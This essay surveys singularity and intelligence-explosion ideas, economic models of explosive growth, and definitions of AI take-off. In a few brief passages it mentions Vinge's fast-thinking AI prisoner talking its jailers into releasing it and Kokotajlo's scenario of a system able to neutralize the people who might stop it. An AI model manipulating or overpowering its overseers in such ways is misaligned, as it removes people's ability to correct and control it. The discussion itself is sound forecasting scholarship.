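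Kurzweil claims that this trend is super-exponential, though other writers often describe it as steadily exponential. When he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, he found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve is finite at every date, and Kurzweil points out that his growth rates also stay finite, so his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

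He applies a simpler rule to technology as a whole, in which the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives that total, while a smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. The lower figure would barely weaken his argument.

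Under the same rule, technology in 2045 changes about 23 times as fast as in 2000. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so nothing special happens to it in that year. Where it seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil sets his date in a chapter on matching the computing power of the human brain, so it depends on a threshold that he chose.

*Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil, extends his trend until all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into about eight hours, some 27 years ahead. The figure appears to come from his remark that twenty years' worth of progress would take 14 years from 2000, and the next twenty only seven. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and the fifteenth period would last about seven and a half hours. But under Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade, the times shrink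 more slowly, and the first four periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The absurd result therefore comes from the critic's extrapolation rather than Kurzweil's rule, which could still fail for other reasons.

Kurzweil's economic forecasts have already done badly. In 2001 he argued that the US economy could grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during a recovery from recession. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free or cheap digital products. He may be partly right, but his forecast was for growth as usually measured.

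### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing several ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can say fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
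| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | What happens after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still | The feedback rapidly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. If the strong event horizon claim is true, nobody can make such a forecast. If the strong explosion claim is true, the forecast is too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors will be doing the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, because if the future after superhuman minds is absolutely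 unpredictable, nobody can predict that those minds will rapidly produce superintelligence.

The core claims don't imply one another either. Technology might keep accelerating because more and more people become engineers and use better tools, without any machine or person surpassing today's best minds. Or technological progress might slow for a century until geneticists produce a few people of unprecedented intelligence, whom nobody can improve further. Those people might make the future impossible for us to predict, without a long acceleration beforehand or an explosion afterwards. An explosion could also begin after decades of stagnation, if one discovery let an AI system improve itself, and nobody could have predicted its date by extrapolating a smooth curve.

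A dated forecast conflicts with the event horizon only if it extends past the arrival of superhuman minds. Vinge dates only that arrival. Kurzweil goes further and predicts that by 2100 nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He explicitly rejects the event horizon. In the 1980s he found it hard to see beyond the arrival of superhuman machines, but after twenty years of thought he concluded that people can reason abstractly about what comes next.

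The idea of an event horizon seems too strong if it means that we can predict nothing beyond the singularity. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves only an equally good player could predict. But a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting any of its moves. Likewise, if we know what a superhuman mind wants, we might predict that it will succeed without knowing how. Vinge himself made general predictions about strongly superhuman minds. He expected them to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

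### An explosion without a singularity

Suppose AI systems take over AI research while people still outperform them at most other work. Four advances that would each have taken human researchers a year instead take six months, three months, six weeks and three weeks. After about eleven months, the systems match the best human specialists in every field. Then they stop improving, perhaps because further gains would need experiments that nobody can speed up.

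This would be an intelligence explosion under recent definitions, which concern the pace of AI progress, because each step takes less time than the last and four years of advances arrive in less than one. Such a ceiling is compatible with the mathematics, since Ord allows for a conceptual or practical upper limit on capability. But no mind would have surpassed ours, so people could follow the systems' reasoning, check their work, and use what they already know about experts and organizations to guess what would happen next. The economic upheaval might be enormous, but it would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

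The case is clear-cut only if the systems are not vastly faster than people. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would find advice to give the jailers that would lead to its release. Speed alone could therefore make minds of human quality hard to predict or control.

Whether the example counts as an intelligence explosion also depends on the definition. Good and Chalmers had in mind machines far more intelligent than humans, so they would not call an advance that stops at human level an intelligence explosion. An explosion as they define it almost guarantees the conditions for Vinge's singularity, but one defined by its pace does not.

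### A singularity without self-improving AI

Suppose that AI systems match good human researchers, but governments enforce a ban on using them to develop better AI. Companies instead use them for research on medicine, energy and materials, which then goes ten times faster than before and makes a century of ordinary progress every ten years. There is no intelligence explosion, because AI capability stays the same. But if that progress included treatments for aging, it would be hard to deny that human life had been irreversibly transformed, which is enough to meet Kurzweil's definition of the singularity.

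He expects a different future. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who would first make themselves even more intelligent. He also accepts that unenhanced people could not keep up with the pace of progress indefinitely. Under the ban, progress becomes ten times faster and then holds that pace, whereas his curve keeps getting steeper. Progress could meet his definition of a singularity without following his trend, and the trend might well require minds that improve themselves.

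Yudkowsky describes another possible speedup, taken from a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. Computers run emulations of scanned human brains as workers, and Hanson concluded that the world economy would then take only months to double. No one in the model is more intelligent than the people alive today, and Yudkowsky cites it to show that an economy can speed up dramatically without the explosion that Good described.

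### Why some researchers dropped the word and economists kept it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopia. He wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. These terms also suited his argument, because he did not want to base the case for taking such machines seriously on extrapolating growth curves, as Kurzweil does. A 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which Yudkowsky recommends as an overview, also has "intelligence explosion" in its title.

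Yudkowsky also complained that many definitions of the singularity came without an argument. The Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Any process that speeds up and later slows down has such a moment, so the definition alone gives no reason to expect anything remarkable. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, has premises that people can dispute.

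Economists who build growth models had less reason to give up the word "singularity", because it has an exact meaning in mathematics. Ord complains of the "almost mystical undertone" in futurists' use of the word and keeps it for models with a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. Economists have not been entirely consistent, however. William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration of growth in which nothing need become infinite.

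### The objection that nothing becomes infinite

One objection to the exact sense is that no physical quantity can become infinite. *Singularity, part 2*, a Foresight Institute essay by a writer with mathematical training, concludes that positive feedback produces exponential growth and never a singularity. It argues that even if the Earth suddenly became solid uranium-235, the explosion would be only exponential.

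The objection that feedback cannot produce a singularity is correct about physical systems but mathematically wrong, because feedback with a growth exponent above 1 does produce one. Ord's defense of such models still applies to physical systems. Whatever stops the growth may have little effect until near the end, so the model can be accurate for most of the growth period.

A small change to the equation from the first section illustrates this. With a growth exponent of 2 and no ceiling, A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at time 1. To add a ceiling of 1,000, multiply the rate of change by a factor that starts near 1 and falls to zero as A approaches the ceiling:

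rate of change of A = A² × (1 − A/1,000)

| Time | A with no ceiling | A with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | infinite | 184 |
| 1.01 | no value | 984 |

The impossible model is accurate to within about 2% for the first nine-tenths of the time. It is badly wrong about the end, but it correctly predicts that A will rise enormously around time 1. For most purposes, that prediction matters more than whether A stops at a thousand or goes to infinity.

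If the ceiling barely affects the curve until late, as the reply holds, then a good fit to the early data is little help in estimating how high the ceiling is. Someone who watched A climb from 1 to 10 could not easily tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of a million. To estimate the ceiling, researchers would need to know what limits the process, such as the physics of computing or the speed of experiments.

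The impossibility of infinite growth rules out an endless series of large jumps in the growth rate, but it doesn't rule out one more. The objection can therefore mislead when someone uses it to choose a forecast, as the Foresight Institute essay does. The essay measures the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, which, on Hanson's figures, rose about 250-fold with agriculture and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. An endless series of jumps like these would lead to infinite growth at a finite date. To avoid this, the essay assumes that each jump is a quarter the size of the one before, so the next is only 15-fold and the economy comes to double every year instead of every 15 years. But another 60-fold jump, which would make the economy double every three months, could still happen before the pattern broke down.

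## The economists' account: a runaway in output

An economy that doubled every three months would break one of the steadiest patterns in economics. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, enough to multiply it roughly twentyfold in 150 years. Conversable Economist reproduces a chart in which income leaves the 2% line during the Great Depression and the Second World War, then returns to it. Electricity, car engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period without raising the growth rate for long. That might mean that AI won't raise it either, or that growth would have slowed without a regular supply of such inventions.

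Economists built much of modern growth theory to fit this record. Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1957 that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and workers receive a roughly constant share of income. Trammell and Korinek explain both facts by a shortage of labor. An economy can turn part of each year's output into more machines, but not into more workers. Because machines are still poor substitutes for workers (σ is no higher than 1), the number of people available to work with them limits how much extra machines can add to output. Output per person can then keep growing only as fast as technology makes each worker more productive, which has been about 2% a year.

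Two centuries of automation are consistent with this account. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) simulates an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly every task. Each time the number of human tasks halves, twice as many workers are available for each one that remains, so automation works like a technology that makes labor more productive. The simulation assumes a σ below 1, which keeps the human tasks scarce and expensive.

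For economists, then, the question about AI is what would stop the supply of workers from limiting output. There is some evidence that it once did not limit output, because for most of history more output led to more people.

### The longer record

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop with two assumptions. The first is that technology improves at a rate proportional to population, because every person has the same chance of inventing something and an invention costs no more to make if more people use it. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the equation from the first section with a growth exponent of 2. Kremer compared this equation with population estimates going back a million years.

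| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

The fit is rough, with population rising about 24,000-fold from the first row to 1960 while its growth rate rose about 6,800-fold. The oldest figures are little better than guesses, though only enormous errors could hide the acceleration. Kremer found further support in societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people went on to have faster growth in technology and population.

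The loop broke in the twentieth century. Kremer argues that people on high incomes have fewer children, so more output no longer produces more inventors. Trammell and Korinek note that the same equations describe a fully automated economy, with machines in place of people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report by Tom Davidson, relies on the same kind of feedback. If machines can do the work of people, more output again means more workers, and growth could resume accelerating. This is probably the best historical argument for expecting AI to change the growth rate even though electricity did not, since electricity made workers more productive but could not be used to build more of them.

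Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead described history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long span. In Hanson's preferred version of the model, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote because, in the model, the change to industry was only half complete.

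Hanson calculated that if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would come to double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but most of the precision comes from his choice of formula. Another formula in the same paper, which adds four exponential curves together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives doubling times anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, which was closer to the actual 37-fold than the 22-fold predicted by his preferred formula. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

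Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats continuous acceleration and separate growth modes as rival explanations of the same facts. Hanson's curves fit much better than a single accelerating curve, but they have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. The single curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. If growth normally accelerates, the steady 2% growth of the last 150 years is an exception that needs a special cause, such as falling birth rates. If growth comes in modes, 2% is normal until something replaces industry. Neither explanation gives much reason to think 2% is permanent.

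Hanson called such a jump a "singularity". In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also from 1998, he used the word for explosive economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he counted the arrivals of farming and industry as past singularities. He argued that no improvement to one small sector could cause the next one. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US GDP. But wages were about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaced human labor would affect almost everything.

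Hanson expected the machines to be brain emulations, and gave three reasons why the economy would grow faster. Factories could make a machine worker much faster than a family and a school can raise a human one. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And an economy that used more computers would spend more on improving them. Hanson stressed that the machines only had to do most important mental work as well as people, and that his forecast didn't depend on how fast they became more intelligent.

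### How Nordhaus turned superintelligence into a growth rate

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, recast the computer scientists' idea in economic terms. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) quotes Good on the ultraintelligent machine in its early pages. Nordhaus then places the Singularity at the point where computers achieve superintelligence and people become "economically superfluous", meaning that they make no difference to economic performance. This replaces Good's test, whether a machine could outthink people, with one about production. Nordhaus also uses "Singularity" for the hypothesis that progress in computing will cross some boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. His models test that hypothesis and contain no measure of intelligence. He published the final version of the paper in an economics journal in 2021.

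Nordhaus points out that the economy "does not run on bits alone". People need goods, such as food, that a phone can't supply, and most production needs energy, materials and labor as well as information. Whether output runs away therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information and everything else, either in what people buy or in how firms produce.

Nordhaus found an early example of someone separating the two ideas in Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a leading economist. Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected them to bring no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks these beliefs conflict. Simon had assumed that capital would keep a roughly constant share of income, an assumption that would no longer hold if machines could replace workers.

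One of Nordhaus's two routes to a Singularity depends on demand. In a simple example, people buy only information and handicrafts, productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1.25. As information gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If that share starts at 2%, it reaches 2.6% after a decade, which is close to what happened to computers in the United States. Overall growth rises only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year. At that pace, information would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending. Growth would eventually level off at around 10% a year, so the demand route produces faster growth but no runaway.

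The supply route can produce a runaway because information is also an input that firms can make more of. Nordhaus supposes that output depends on labor, which stays fixed, and on information capital, such as computers and software, which becomes 10% more productive every year. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is below 1, labor holds production back and growth in output per person eventually falls to zero. If σ is exactly 1 and capital earns a third of income, growth settles at 5% a year. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises toward 100%, the economy comes to consist of computers producing more and better computers, and growth has no upper limit.

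This surprised Nordhaus enough that he ran a simulation. With σ at 1.25, growth is "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth reaches 200% a year in year 80, even though workers by then receive a tiny share of income. Hanson observed in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates here even though technology improves at a constant 10% a year. An economist can therefore describe a runaway in output without assuming that AI improves AI, or that anything except output improves faster and faster.

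Nothing in the model justifies choosing a σ of 1.25. Nordhaus concluded from his own tests on US data that the Singularity was not near.

### Growth explosions without superintelligence

Nordhaus's definition doesn't specify how far growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nordhaus's supply route leads to a Type I explosion.

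"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" suggests that Vinge appears to be predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. The Type I label fits Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth better than the Type II label fits Vinge's limit on prediction, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Both men were also writing about minds and technology, whereas the two types are defined by economic growth, so classifying their claims this way means restating them in economic terms.

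**Automating the production of goods** gives a Type I explosion. Once machines can do every task, output is simply A × K, where K is the quantity of machines and A is technology. The growth rate is

growth rate of output = g + s × A − δ

where g is the rate at which technology improves, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose machines produce a third of their own value each year, s is 20%, δ is 5% and technology improves by an ordinary 2% a year. Growth starts at 3.7%, reaches about 10% after 35 years, 24% after 70 and 50% after 105. Better technology raises the return on every machine, including the machines that make machines, so steady progress in technology produces accelerating growth in output.

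**Automating the production of ideas** can give a Type II explosion, even if people still make all the goods. Better ideas raise output, some of the output pays for more research machines, and these find more ideas. To show how this works, Aghion and colleagues let A stand in for the machines as well, which gives

rate of change of A = A^(1 + φ)

where φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above 0, the solution is

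A = 1 / (A₀^(−φ) − φ × t)^(1/φ)

where A₀ is the level of technology at the start. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at time 1/(φ × A₀^φ). If φ is one half and A₀ is 1, this happens at time 2. If A₀ is 4, it happens at time 1. The version that tracks machines and ideas separately also reaches infinity, because the growth rates of both keep rising, and rise quickly enough.

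This is the familiar equation with a growth exponent of 1 + φ, so Solomonoff and Moravec would have recognized it. But here A is the stock of ideas for producing goods, which could consist entirely of ideas for better crops and batteries.

**Automating only some tasks** can also give a Type II explosion. In this example σ is 1 and people remain necessary for both production and research. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do, β the share of research tasks, and a the power to which ideas enter the production of goods. The condition for a singularity is that

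a/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) is greater than 1

The first factor describes how strongly better ideas increase the stock of machines, and the second how strongly more machines increase the stock of ideas. If their product is above 1, an increase in either stock raises the other, which in turn raises the first by more than the original increase.

The last step of the original proof was wrong, but the result is unchanged. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) published a shorter one by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and wrote that he wished he had come up with it himself in 2017. The shorter proof rescales machines and ideas so that the diminishing returns drop out of each one's own equation. The rescaled stock of ideas then grows at least as fast as the solution to a simple growth equation whose exponent is above 1 exactly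 when the condition holds.

How much automation the condition requires depends on φ and σ. If a is 1, φ is one half and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share needs to be only a little over a third. But that value of φ is optimistic. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the whole US economy that corresponds to a φ of about −2, if twice as much research input yields twice as much research. At that value, ideas get harder to find so quickly that machines would have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks. Automating research alone would not produce a singularity, since that requires a φ above 0. And if σ is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues assume in most of their chapter, no share short of 100% is enough.

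None of these examples requires a machine more intelligent than a person. The machines only have to do the tasks that people do now, and the economy has to be able to build more of them. Aghion and colleagues add that the examples could be read as producing superintelligence as a by-product, because technology that improves every task also improves mental tasks. Only their fourth example starts with a machine that improves its own intelligence. Output is therefore the natural thing for an economist to explain. An intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a growth explosion, and mass-producing machines with ordinary human abilities is another.

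### How fast is explosive?

Type I and Type II explosions are defined by the long-run path of output, so nobody could observe that one had begun. An economy growing at 4% a year might be in the early stages of a Type I explosion. Several researchers therefore use a threshold, which Davidson set at growth in world output of more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the usual rate of 3%, and it would double output in less than three years instead of 23.

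Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, refined the definition to require that world output in a year exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a war cut output from 100 to 60 and it then rose to 84 in a year, that 40% growth would not count as explosive, because output would still be below 130. They also require statistical agencies to measure output at least as well as those in rich countries do now, including the value of new kinds of products.

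Growth can meet the threshold for explosive growth without being either type of explosion, as it would if it jumped to 35% a year and stayed there. A Type I explosion could also take three centuries to reach 30% a year, which would make it irrelevant to anyone alive today.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what it would take to pass 30% growth without any progress in technology, simply by building more machines and more AI workers. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of AI hardware. At that cost, the economy would need to invest 20% of its output, which is a normal rate for a rich country. But if an AI worker cost $150,000, growth in the same model would be only about 6%. The $15,000 estimate also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it leaves out the cost of a robot body, which many jobs would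 need.

They offer two further arguments. First, if investment multiplies ideas as well as workers, output rises more than in proportion to the resources that go into it, and growth accelerates. Second, if AI took over much of the economy's work within a few years, output could jump during those years even if growth then slowed. After weighing the arguments against nine objections, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

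### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek group the models by whether AI automates production, research or both. Machines can replicate themselves if AI automates production, and improve themselves if it automates research. Computer scientists who write about an intelligence explosion mostly mean self-improvement, but in the growth models, replication is the more reliable cause of rapid growth.

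Suppose every robot can build one more robot each year. Their number doubles annually, so one robot becomes 32 after five years. This is very fast exponential growth. If the technology also improves, so that the robots double their number in the first year, triple it in the second, quadruple it in the third and so on, one robot becomes 720 in the same time. The improvement could come from human engineers working at their usual pace.

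Self-replicating machines don't have to be cheap at first. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine able to do any worker's job can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. The break-even price depends on how much capital each worker already has. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States are $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income, the simple model implies that such a machine would already pay for itself at any price below about $850,000. The obstacle at present is that nobody can build one, and the calculation suggests that its price would matter less than people might suppose.

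Natural resources could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which output also needs land, whose quantity is fixed and whose owners receive 5% of income. If σ between land and everything else is 1, automation raises growth to a new steady rate instead of making it accelerate forever. Growth of 2% before automation would rise to about 27% afterwards, because machines would account for 95% of production instead of a third. Output would then double every three years, although this rate is just below the 30% that defines explosive growth and is not a growth explosion of either type.

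The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Under the economy-wide estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, it would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to a half, though a burst of progress could come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. They estimate that the number these chips could run has been doubling about every ten months. During the burst, the virtual researchers might also work out how to automate production. Estimates for chips and software alone also favor acceleration much more than the economy-wide estimate does.

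| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Machines and labor are the only inputs | Rises without limit (Type I) |
| Production | Land is also necessary, with σ at 1 | Much faster but steady |
| Research | Ideas quickly get harder to find | Somewhat faster |
| Research | Ideas get harder to find only slowly | Infinite at a finite date (Type II) |
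| Research | Extra researchers can't raise the pace beyond a fixed maximum | Somewhat faster but steady |
| Research | Inventors invest less because rivals overtake them sooner | Could go either way |
| Both | Most values of the other quantities | Infinite at a finite date (Type II) |

The table covers a wide range because the models are based on different explanations of why growth has been steady until now. If the cause is a shortage of researchers, AI can end the shortage. If research consists of experiments that people must do one after another, or if firms stop innovating when their inventions become obsolete too soon, adding researchers may change little. Economists have not settled which explanation is right, and the record of 2% growth fits all of them.

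When AI automates both production and research, the outcomes vary much less. Machines make more machines and also better ones, which together overcome even a fairly strong tendency for ideas to get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources to stop the process eventually, but not soon, since people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would match that supply of sunlight in about 33 years.

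## Take-off, measured by capability and by world output

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or to much faster economic growth. Growth models mostly describe where an economy ends up, and many allow a century or more to get there, whereas debates about take-off are mostly about how long the passage will take. Some writers time it by what AI systems can do and others by what the world economy produces, so the same take-off can be fast in capability and slow in output.

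### Timing the machines

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines take-off by machine capability, without reference to the economy. It starts when a machine reaches human level and ends when one reaches superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on take-off, a fast take-off takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Along the way, the machine reaches a point Bostrom calls the crossover, when most of the inputs to its further improvement come from the machine itself. Later it becomes as capable as the whole of human civilization.

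The older labels "hard", for a sudden take-off, and "soft", for a gradual one, are less precise. In the debates between Yudkowsky and Hanson, a hard take-off also came to suggest a single AI system pulling far ahead of everyone else, whereas Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together. If a hundred companies all went from human-level AI to superintelligence in the same week, the take-off would be hard in the sense of being sudden, but not in the sense of one system pulling ahead.

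### Timing the economy

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output. Take-off is slow if output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, it is fast.

Christiano chose output because he thought the real disagreement was about the world before superintelligence. He reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI, and its use will change the world almost as much as the later system would (debated at length in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). World output adds up the effects of all that use, and he considered it a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantages. If take-off is slow in his sense, superintelligence will arrive when the world is already in upheaval and people are probably alarmed. If it is fast, growth might go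 from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year", and whoever built the decisive system could overpower everyone else.

The test is therefore whether the world has several years of large economic effects before overwhelming ones. It does not limit how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) calls the two ideas capabilities take-off and impact take-off. He thinks impact take-off is probably more important and harder to forecast, because more things influence it. A fast capabilities take-off makes a fast impact take-off more likely, but he points out that either can be fast while the other is slow.

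### Two futures in opposite order

Suppose AI matches people at nearly all mental work in January 2030 and far surpasses them by September. Regulators take years to approve its inventions, and builders take years to build factories, so world output keeps growing by 4% a year until the end of 2035.

Under Bostrom's definition, this take-off was moderate, because it lasted eight months and was over by September 2030. Christiano's test gives no result for the whole six years, because world output rose by only 27% and so did not double within four years, let alone one. An economist looking at world output in December 2035 would find growth a little above its usual 3% and no sign of the take-off.

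The result of Christiano's test depends on what happens after the eight months in 2030, which are identical in the following three cases. If output grows by 20% a year from 2036 to 2039, slightly more than doubling over those four years, and then doubles again in 2040 alone, take-off was slow. If regulators suddenly relent and output doubles during 2036, take-off was fast. If growth rises to 10% and stays there, the test never gives a result.

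In a scenario with the conditions reversed, AI reaches human level in January 2030 but improves so gradually that it is not far beyond people until 2055. Companies, however, have cheap AI workers, plenty of robots and permission to use them. Output grows by 4% a year in 2030 and 2031, by 10% in 2032 and by 30% in 2033, and then doubles in 2034. It rises by only 55% in the four years before the doubling, so take-off is fast under Christiano's test. It is slow under Bostrom's definition because AI takes 25 years to go from human level to far beyond it.

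| | Rapid capability, delayed use | Gradual capability, rapid use |
|---|---|---|
| From human level to far beyond it | January to September 2030 | 2030 to 2055 |
| First four-year doubling of output | 2036 to 2039 | None before the one-year doubling |
| First one-year doubling of output | 2040 | 2034 |
| Bostrom's definition | Moderate | Slow |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast |

The future in which AI capability grows gradually but its use spreads rapidly is harder to believe, because doubling world output in a year would take an enormous amount of new equipment. But people may adopt AI more quickly as it gets better, which Davidson gives as a reason to expect something in that direction.

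Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a similar pair of scenarios in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. In one, a government and a technology company pool the country's computing centers to create a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralize the people who might stop it but far too expensive to transform the economy, so output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In the other, useful inventions take years to be deployed while research speeds up, and growth jumps from 3% to 300%.

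Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before output accelerates. He compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and it can't be used to estimate how likely the same order of events is with AI. But it shows that power can shift on a vast scale with little visible change in world output.

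Yudkowsky went further in his debate with Christiano. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI system killed everyone, because regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from doing most of what it could in the economy. On that view, nobody would observe a take-off in output, slow or fast.

### How fast a "slow" take-off is

Output must grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, about six times the usual rate. By Davidson's figures, world growth last averaged more than 5% over a five-year period in 1974. A rate of 19% is still below the 30% that defines explosive growth, but Christiano expects growth to pass 30% before output doubles in a single year. An economist who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth therefore disagrees with both sides of the take-off debate.

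Even a finite-time singularity can count as a slow take-off. With a growth exponent of 2, successive doublings of output might take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, and output would become infinite eight years after the first doubling began. This take-off is slow because the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts. The same is true of any exponent above 1 and up to 3. According to Davidson, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before, as with an exponent of 2.

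Davidson turned the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Between 1100 and 1913, when growth was accelerating, the ratios were between 2 and 2.7, and they have stayed below 2 since. For the arrival of advanced AI, he expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the historical record for doublings that would count as fast under Christiano's rule and found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are so rough that this is weak evidence of a precedent.

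Christiano has also said that slow take-off would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about 150 years, slow take-off would take between 18 months and 15 years.

### Speed, smoothness and starting date

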